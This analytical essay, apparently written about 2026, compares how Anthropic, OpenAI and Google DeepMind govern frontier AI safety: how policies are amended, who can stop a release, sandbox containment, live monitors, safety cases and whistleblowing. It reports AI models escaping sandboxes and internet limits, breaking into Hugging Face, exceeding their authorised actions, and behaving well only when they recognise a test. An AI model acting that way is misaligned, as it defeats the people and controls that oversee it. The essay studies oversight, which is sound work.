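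Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. That promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

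Neither promise covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the case the rewrite was about. The promises also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits it will often lack that information. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

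Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a regulatory filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A document from the day before said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true because Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it expects progress to double, for reasons that plausibly include automation, with further acceleration likely.

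Doubling here means two years' normal progress in one. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in that time to meet this definition. Under version 3.4, such a doubling doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and search the records for threats, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly, and start ambitious security research. In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

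OpenAI sets a higher threshold for the same danger but requires a stronger response. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if, for example, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### Amending a policy and breaking it

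Critics think Anthropic dropped its most important promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group. One is that version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the list with examples of costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those examples are evidence of how Anthropic has behaved, but they don't restore the commitments.

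A defender of the change can reply that amending a policy is different from breaking it. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document. Under the current version, the board must approve any change, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log what changed. Outsiders would have been worse off if Anthropic had left the old promise in the policy and quietly ignored it.

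This is a good answer to the charge of non-compliance, but it doesn't show that the new policy is adequate. A limit is valuable partly because it stays in place when it becomes hard to meet. Suppose the tank company lowers its minimum oxygen limit from 19.5% to 18% a week before one of its sites would have failed an inspection, following its own procedure and announcing the change to everyone. Every later compliance review may be clean, but the workers have less protection than before.

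Anthropic's earlier amendments can look like this too. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the required three-month interval ended. It extended the interval to six months, which would have made the same tests almost three months early. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. In May 2025, it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, the same month it first applied the standard to a model.

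Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for automated research in July 2026. It clarified that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools doubled the pace of progress while other causes halved it, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because the company wants to detect progress that is speeding up. It still declared the threshold met four months later. Other amendments in 2026 added scrutiny, for example by letting a trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews.

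Anthropic also slowed down without the old pledge. On 30 November 2026 it announced a delay in training its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

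This counts against the prediction that a company without a pledge would never accept a costly delay. But Anthropic chose when the delay would start and how long it would last. Under the old commitment, outsiders could at least have asked whether the required safeguards were ready before training resumed. The rules may change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering an update to keep humans in control of model development.

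A developer could make its promises more credible and still keep some flexibility. For example, it could require 90 days' notice before any amendment that weakens a safeguard, and keep the original safeguard for models already in training. An emergency exception would need a published reason and an end date.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to lower its requirements for a kind of ability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability of that kind and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

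OpenAI's reason is similar to Anthropic's. Once people can get dangerous help elsewhere, a strict safeguard on one company's model prevents less harm, while legitimate users still face false alarms and refusals.

The developer with the weakest safeguards could lead all the others to weaken theirs. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. A release that adds little risk alone may also add more once several companies reason the same way.

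The clause offers some protection against a company quietly relaxing its safeguards, because its conditions make any change made under it visible. But the framework also directs OpenAI's internal advisers to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without anyone invoking the clause or publicly acknowledging the influence.

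OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements differ most when nobody knows how safe their rivals are, and in that case OpenAI's default is stricter. OpenAI keeps its normal requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has weaker safeguards, while Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has good evidence that its rivals are either far behind or safe. The difference matters because companies keep many of their safeguards secret.

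Google DeepMind has taken a position between the two. In its 2025 framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was also rewriting its framework, because the text, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to a break-in by an unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early signs that another model, Astra, had dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was also a "living document".

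On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model the company had put at that level. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had paused some training in August. Because it also writes the standard, it decides when a halt can end. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but the update was apparently still in progress when Astra did.

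In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says that it now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies now rely more on arguments and less on fixed lists of safeguards, but OpenAI has added points at which a model is held until a decision is made.

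### Two documents for one company

Both companies also publish a document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic first published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025.

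One reason to separate Anthropic's voluntary policy from its legal compliance document is that a single document would need two definitions of its most important term, "catastrophic risk". Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats, while California's statute sets specific limits. Anthropic also wants to keep the voluntary policy short enough to focus on the worst risks.

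Legal exposure is probably another reason for a developer to keep a separate voluntary policy. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a company's lawyers will want the framework to include only promises the company is certain it can keep. A voluntary policy can include more ambitious goals. It also lets the company put its hardest promises where a regulator may be unable to enforce them.

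Calvin makes a version of this complaint about Anthropic. In the list that thezvi reproduces, he says the compliance framework, which is written for regulators, is weaker than the voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company. If Anthropic starts using a much riskier model internally, the voluntary policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk. Missing that deadline would break the voluntary policy but, if Calvin is right, not the compliance framework.

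A developer's legal document can also cover more risks than its other safety framework. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework because it thought the problem needed society-wide solutions and didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the first version had included a threshold for a model able to persuade almost anyone. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Its CBRN tier includes nuclear and radiological dangers, which the Preparedness Framework lists only as subjects for further research.

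Neither document simply overrides the other. Anthropic writes that it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from its voluntary policy. In practice, staff who want to comply with both have to follow the stricter requirement on each point, but they may not know which is stricter, especially when only one document changes.

A finding that a company "complied with its framework" means little unless the reviewer names the document and its version. Anthropic alone had six versions of its voluntary policy in force at different times between January and July 2026.

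## Who inside an AI company applies the framework, and who can stop a release?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the staff who test new models for dangerous abilities have no formal power to hold back a release. They pass their results up a chain in which some people write reports, others advise and a few executives decide. The company's response when a model reaches a threshold therefore depends on who sees the results and what the person deciding would lose from a delay.

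### Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the internal criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Someone who thinks a test was too easy can therefore get that objection to the people who decide, even if the drafters disagree.

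The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for developing and releasing models. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. So Anthropic does not ordinarily require its directors to approve the decision.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. This exception is sensible because executives under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting. But someone has to judge how heavily the case depends on it, and drafters could avoid the extra approval by playing down the comparison with rivals.

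Risk Reports don't accompany every release, so they can't be the check that each model must pass. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions about development and deployment. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in unclear cases, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of possible violations. This is a lot for one employee, who could read an unclear rule generously and then approve a release under that reading, in effect checking their own work.

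The policy's rules on procedure and governance don't cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both must approve, either can stop a release by refusing. But the officer is an employee, and the officer's refusal may not last long if the chief executive can replace them.

The board has more control over the policy itself, since it must approve any amendment. Anthropic also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. They can't stop a release either, but executives would find it hard to quietly ignore a warning that 200 colleagues had read.

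### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI divides safety work among several teams. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that measures dangerous abilities, research teams that work on safety and alignment, and platform teams that monitor how people use released models. According to a job listing described by SiliconANGLE (2025), the head of preparedness leads the technical work behind the Preparedness Framework and is part of the larger Safety Systems organisation.

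Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached a threshold or ask for deeper tests. Staff also write a report on the safeguards, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and what risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones.

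OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This means the disruption from a delay can count against it twice, first when the group chooses what to recommend and again when leadership decides whether to accept the recommendation. Advisers who want leadership to keep listening might limit their recommendations this way even without the instruction.

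When OpenAI announced the advisory group in December 2023, it said that reports would go to leadership and the board at the same time and that the board could reverse leadership's decisions, ETV Bharat reported. In 2024, OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, according to *An update on our safety & security practices*, with Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns.

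Under the 2024 arrangement, company leadership briefs the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee's regular contact with the safety teams helps, but a director who hears about a model mainly from the executives who want to release it is in a poor position to stop them. Sending the advisers' reports to executives and directors at the same time, as OpenAI promised in 2023, would avoid this problem with almost no extra work.

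In the European Union, a second board oversees the risks under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators. This is the board of OpenAI Ireland, which provides the company's most capable models there.

### Google DeepMind's councils

At Google DeepMind, corporate councils review and approve the company's response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, an early warning that it may be close to a dangerous ability. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison published on the forum LessWrong, quotes the framework's list of three possible councils: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

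The power to approve is stronger than the power to recommend. But the quoted text introduces the councils with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so it doesn't specify which of them must see a given plan. If one council were known to be strict, a team in a hurry would have reason to choose another. In addition, the councils approve a response plan, which isn't quite the same as approving a release.

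| Company | Who | Role | Formal power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Assess risks and draft the Risk Report | None |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Judge the assessment and decide what follows | Decide |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision and the internal criticism | Must approve the report if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |
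| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards | Recommends |
| OpenAI | Leadership | Accepts or rejects the advice | Decides |
| OpenAI | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Oversee leadership's decisions | Can delay a release |
| Google DeepMind | One or more councils | Review the response plan | Approve the plan |

### Three stages of a model's life

These arrangements developed mainly around a model's public release, but employees may use the model for months before then. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described three stages, with a safety review before a model can move from one to the next.

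In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access. OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends mainly on containment. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes or contact other agents they are meant to be isolated from.

The next stage is internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, employees can then give the model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring at this stage, because a model without such access isn't much use to staff. In the last stage, external deployment, people outside the company get access.

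OpenAI had good reason to add an intermediate gate. Its 2025 framework covered some internal use, such as large-scale use of a model with High cyber ability, but most of its requirements for High models applied at release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that an internal model built for long tasks had failed in new ways that existing pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. The company paused staff access and used the failures to write new tests.

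After the break-in at Hugging Face, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the danger of internal deployment to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*). A review held only before public release would come too late to prevent such an accident.

Three reviews are much better than one only if they can catch different flaws. Suppose each review has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous flaw. If the reviews are independent, at least one will catch it 94% of the time. If all three rely on the same tests, the chance may stay close to 60%, because a flaw that those tests miss once will usually get past them again. Testing missed the failures in July, which appeared in use. So the review before public release should probably give more weight to what happened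 while employees were using the model than to another run of the earlier tests.

It is less clear who carries out these reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group received a Capabilities Report on every covered model before deployment. "May" could mean only that routine research-stage decisions don't need senior advisers, or it could mean that a team can move a model into internal use without the group seeing it. An outside reviewer would need to know which meaning applies.

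During research, people closer to the work have the power to stop it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

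This rule is good because uncertainty leads to a stop without anyone having to persuade an executive first. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. Nearly all of the delay, which could be as long as an hour, is therefore for detecting the problem and deciding what to do. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Public releases don't seem to have an equivalent rule that holds a model back whenever the reviewers can't agree.

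### What a safety case adds

A test report can show that a model scored below a limit on ten tests without anyone claiming that the model is safe. A safety case starts with that claim, and its author has to show how the evidence supports it. The conclusion holds only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. This matters for stage reviews because an argument that a model is safe in a sandbox because it can't reach the internet doesn't show that the same model is safe once an employee has connected it to Slack.

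*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for a developer to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including for internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applied the idea to training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

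OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, lists many of the details. A training run's safety case could use them roughly as follows. The main claim is that the run won't harm anyone outside the company. It depends on smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- Training doesn't teach the model to cheat. Staff and AI agents have cleaned the training data, and the automated graders penalise attempts to exploit the tests.
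- The model can't get out. Earlier versions of it have attacked the sandbox, and staff have closed the gaps they found.
- Someone will notice if it tries. A live monitor watches its actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.
- Investigators can find out what happened. The system stores transcripts where neither the model nor the staff can alter them.

A reviewer can challenge each of these claims separately. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well only then, which would weaken the first claim but not the second. OpenAI suggests tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which a run must stop. The company turns part of a general standard into an exact rule by choosing the level before the results come in, when nobody yet knows which choice would delay the run.

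OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects rigorous ones to be harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.

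Reviewers who approve hundreds of routine justifications a month could start treating approval as a formality. This undermined the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, where people signed documents they hadn't read. Recording how often reviewers send a justification back would help, since a rate close to zero would suggest that nobody is reading the justifications.

### Naming Astra a Critical model

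On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It had several days of preliminary tests and some assessments from outside experts, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't yet made a final determination but had already paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI was right not to wait for proof, because waiting would have meant running a possibly dangerous model for weeks under the old rules.

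Khaleej Times also reported a post in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available because it thought reserving powerful models for a small group was a poor strategy. OpenAI hadn't finished assessing the model, and anyone who later advised on its release would know what outcome he wanted. He may well have been right about the strategy, but it is harder for advisers to tell their boss that a model isn't ready once he has promised it to the public.

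The safety rules delayed the work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams whose training runs didn't meet the requirements would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there".

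On 1 September, after further evidence and tests, OpenAI wrote that "we now believe" Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, the company began releasing Astra to selected organisations and said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days.

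OpenAI restricted what the model would do for most users more than who could use it. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. This gave Altman the wide release he wanted and may have been a reasonable compromise, but it relies heavily on the refusals because the model everyone uses still has the dangerous ability.

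The phrase "We now believe" doesn't identify who made the finding. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can determine that a model has crossed a threshold, so the group itself may have decided on the Critical label. Leadership was responsible for deciding whether to release the model. An outsider can date both decisions and knows in general terms what evidence supported the label, but can't tell from the wording whether the group recommended the release, what conditions it asked for or whether any member objected. An outsider would need those facts to judge how much influence the group had.

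### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Less is public about the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back, and cited that decision as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That explanation doesn't identify the standard, the test or the person who decided.

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published in September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. According to that report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The account is second-hand and outsiders haven't seen the tests, but it fits with what OpenAI later confirmed.

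If the account is accurate, the company stopped the release because of how the model behaved, not because it had gained a new capability. The 2025 framework allows for that. One of the arguments it suggests for safeguards against a misaligned model is that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones. Tests in which the model exceeded its instructions would undermine that argument, and the advisory group could have found the safeguards insufficient as a result.

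It is not known whether the group advised against the release. If it did, and leadership gave up an October launch as a result, that is good evidence that its advice influences leadership. If leadership decided by itself, the decision shows only that the executives were cautious that autumn. They had other reasons to be cautious, because the company was under investigation and had just stopped training its most capable models after a research model got past its internet restrictions. A similar sacrifice in a quiet month, with no reporters asking questions, would be better evidence.

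OpenAI could settle such questions by keeping a dated record of each release decision, including the advice, the evidence, any dissent and the name of whoever made the decision. The company needn't publish the full record, since advisers may be less frank if they expect their words to become public. The board and an outside reviewer could see all of it, and the public could learn whether leadership had followed the advice.

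### Should the person with the launch date decide?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make the final decision on safety also run the business. Glaese's title covers both research and safety, and a chief executive is responsible for both launch dates and accidents.

There are good arguments for giving one executive control of both budgets. That executive can quickly take expensive steps, as OpenAI's leaders did in August when they paused training and kept the largest planned run on hold. A committee without authority over the researchers would have had to negotiate. A single executive also can't blame anyone else. Three organisations helped approve the Nimrod's safety case, and each could assume that another had checked it.

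Executives sometimes give up something they want. In July, OpenAI withdrew an internal model that was popular with its staff, and an employee said that doing so slowed the company down. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the decision but thought it a bad sign that this counted as good news.

The argument against letting an executive decide on releases is that the company would bear only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose that delaying a release costs the company $1 billion and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $200 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $20 billion. The delay is worth it for society because it prevents $2 billion of expected harm. But it saves the company only $0.2 billion in expectation, so an executive who considers only the company's interests will release the model, even with perfectly accurate advice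 about the risk.

Giving the safety staff a veto would create the opposite problem. If the chance of an accident were 0.1%, the delay would prevent only $0.2 billion of expected harm and wouldn't be worth its $1 billion cost. Staff whose bosses judge them only by accidents would still want the delay. They might also hold back some objections if each one meant a fight with the rest of the company.

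Critics think the commercial side has been winning. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested this accusation, and it is hard to reconcile with a summer of expensive pauses, although those pauses came after the Hugging Face break-in. The Boeing and Columbia cases are a reason to take the concern seriously, because in both, the reviewers' pay or budget depended on the organisation whose work they were checking.

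A company can keep a single decision-maker and still make it easier to stop a release than to approve one. For example, it could let each of five named people, including the head of preparedness and a director, pause a release for one week a year without having to convince anyone else. If none of the pauses overlapped, they would add up to five weeks a year, which is shorter than the delay Anthropic chose for its next model in November.

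Leadership could still overrule the advisory group, but it would have to give its reasons in writing and get the board committee's consent before the release. NASA's administrator had to overrule his chief engineer and head of safety openly in 2006, and everyone involved knew whose decision it was. For a rule like that to work at an AI company, the directors would need the advisers' own report and enough time to read it before the release.

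## How do AI developers check their own compliance?

A record of who approved a release is useful only if someone later compares it with the framework. In the clearest published example, from October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's text.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

The simplest was that staff had overrun the three-month testing interval by three days, which Anthropic said had allowed them to do better tests.

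Staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing whether a model can work by itself. The company thought the new tasks better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text as well.

Some tests left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full abilities, such as asking it to reason in writing before it answers, or letting it try many times and counting the best attempt. These techniques can change the results a lot. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

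The last shortfall concerned a safety margin. Anthropic's policy called for tests that would give a warning while a model still needed at least a sixfold increase in scale to reach a dangerous ability. The company retested after each fourfold increase, so a model shouldn't have been able to reach the ability between tests. But in one area, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish this margin. Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

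Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the three-day delay but less certain for the missing testing techniques, because a dangerous model that does badly on a weak test looks the same as a safe one.

### Learning or loosening

Anthropic responded to the missing techniques mainly by changing what staff did, and began tracking such gaps. It responded to the other three shortfalls by changing the policy. According to its change log, it extended the interval to six months, stopped specifying tests in advance and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. If it had behaved the same way the next year, it would have had one shortfall to report instead of four.

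The missing techniques suggest that the old interval did lead to rushed tests, which is a fair argument for the longer one. But the longer interval would help only if the rushed tests were quite bad. Suppose a careful test detects a dangerous ability 90% of the time. With six months between tests, the company would take about 3.7 months on average to discover the ability. Rushed tests every three months would find it sooner unless each one detected it less than 58% of the time. Anthropic gave no detection rates, but it could estimate them by running a rushed and a careful version of the same tests on one model.

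The sixfold margin is a different case, because a rule that nobody knows how to test doesn't protect anyone. But removing the margin left the policy without a fixed figure for how far a model had to be from a dangerous ability.

Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted that it is hard to work out exact safeguards in advance, but objected that flexible requirements make the decision procedure very important, and that Anthropic's procedure was little more than the chief executive and the scaling officer deciding. However, the rewritten policy also added internal critique and outside expert comment on the company's assessments.

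In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) comments on Anthropic's later amendments. He points out that a company will never write strict rules if it can never relax them, but he thinks the bar for relaxing them should be much higher than it is, especially when a rule is about to constrain the company. By that standard, the 2024 changes look better than some later ones, since Anthropic admitted the shortfalls when it relaxed the rules. But none of the four findings led to a stricter rule, which makes it harder to call the changes learning.

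### Eleven months with the filters off

Anthropic has since reported a larger lapse. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its August Risk Report that until April 2026 these classifiers hadn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

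This was probably a breach of the policy, though the wording leaves some room for argument. Since October 2024, Anthropic had allowed lighter safeguards for trusted users if it combined access controls with monitoring. But outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers the policy is about. Because logging was off, nobody was monitoring the traffic either.

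To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

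The random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts is weaker evidence than the 62. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic also wrote that an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its vendors. A red-teaming job would have been enough, so an attacker would have been hardest to spot in these transcripts. Reading all 378 would have been a small job for a company of Anthropic's size.

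Anthropic's February report missed the gap because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has corrected its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also says, correctly, that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

The company deserves some credit for publishing this. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all, and The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI disclosed the failures of the internal model it withdrew in July, but that account was mainly about how the model behaved. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that a separate failure at Anthropic went unnoticed for about three months and that the company began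 its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### Reporting a breach from inside

Employees may know about a problem long before a review finds it. In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy for reporting breaches of the scaling policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how it worked. (AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules.)

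Under the 2025 policy, an engineer who found the setting that turned off the contractors' filters could have reported it anonymously through a tool called NAVEX. The report would have gone to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if it was about the officer's own behaviour. But a complaint about how the company had applied an unclear rule might well have reached the officer who had interpreted it.

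Anthropic gave its staff a new version of its reporting policy in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The new version added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route is useful because an engineer who isn't sure what a setting does may not want to start by accusing someone.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy requires that the engineer have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the scaling officer. If her report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy also requires the company to investigate promptly, document its findings and take corrective action if she is right. The company updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company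 must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

Sending complaints about the officer to a director is an improvement, since the president is also part of management. The weakness is that the company decides whether a breach is "material". If it decides that one isn't, the board could wait almost three months to hear about it.

The policy promises that people who make reports will be protected from retaliation. It also rules out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anonymity may not help much if only three engineers knew about the setting, because their manager could probably guess which of them had reported it.

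AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that suggest the danger is real. In successful whistleblower cases, 75% of people had first reported the problem inside the company, compared with 95% in cases of retaliation. If the successful cases were typical of all reports, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. But the successful cases may not be typical, and an employer also can't easily punish someone who goes to a regulator without its knowledge.

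The contractors were best placed to notice the missing filters, but it wasn't clear whether they could use the channel. AIWI found that Anthropic had written the policy for employees and board members, and that it seemed to include research partners, but AIWI couldn't establish how far it covered other outside workers. Anthropic lists other options for outsiders: a form for reporting security flaws, bug bounties and an email address for safety problems.

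Outside reports can help a developer stop a problem quickly. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, although the contractors had had access for several weeks. The missing filters were harder for an outsider to recognise, because a contractor who had never seen a request blocked had no particular reason to think anything was wrong.

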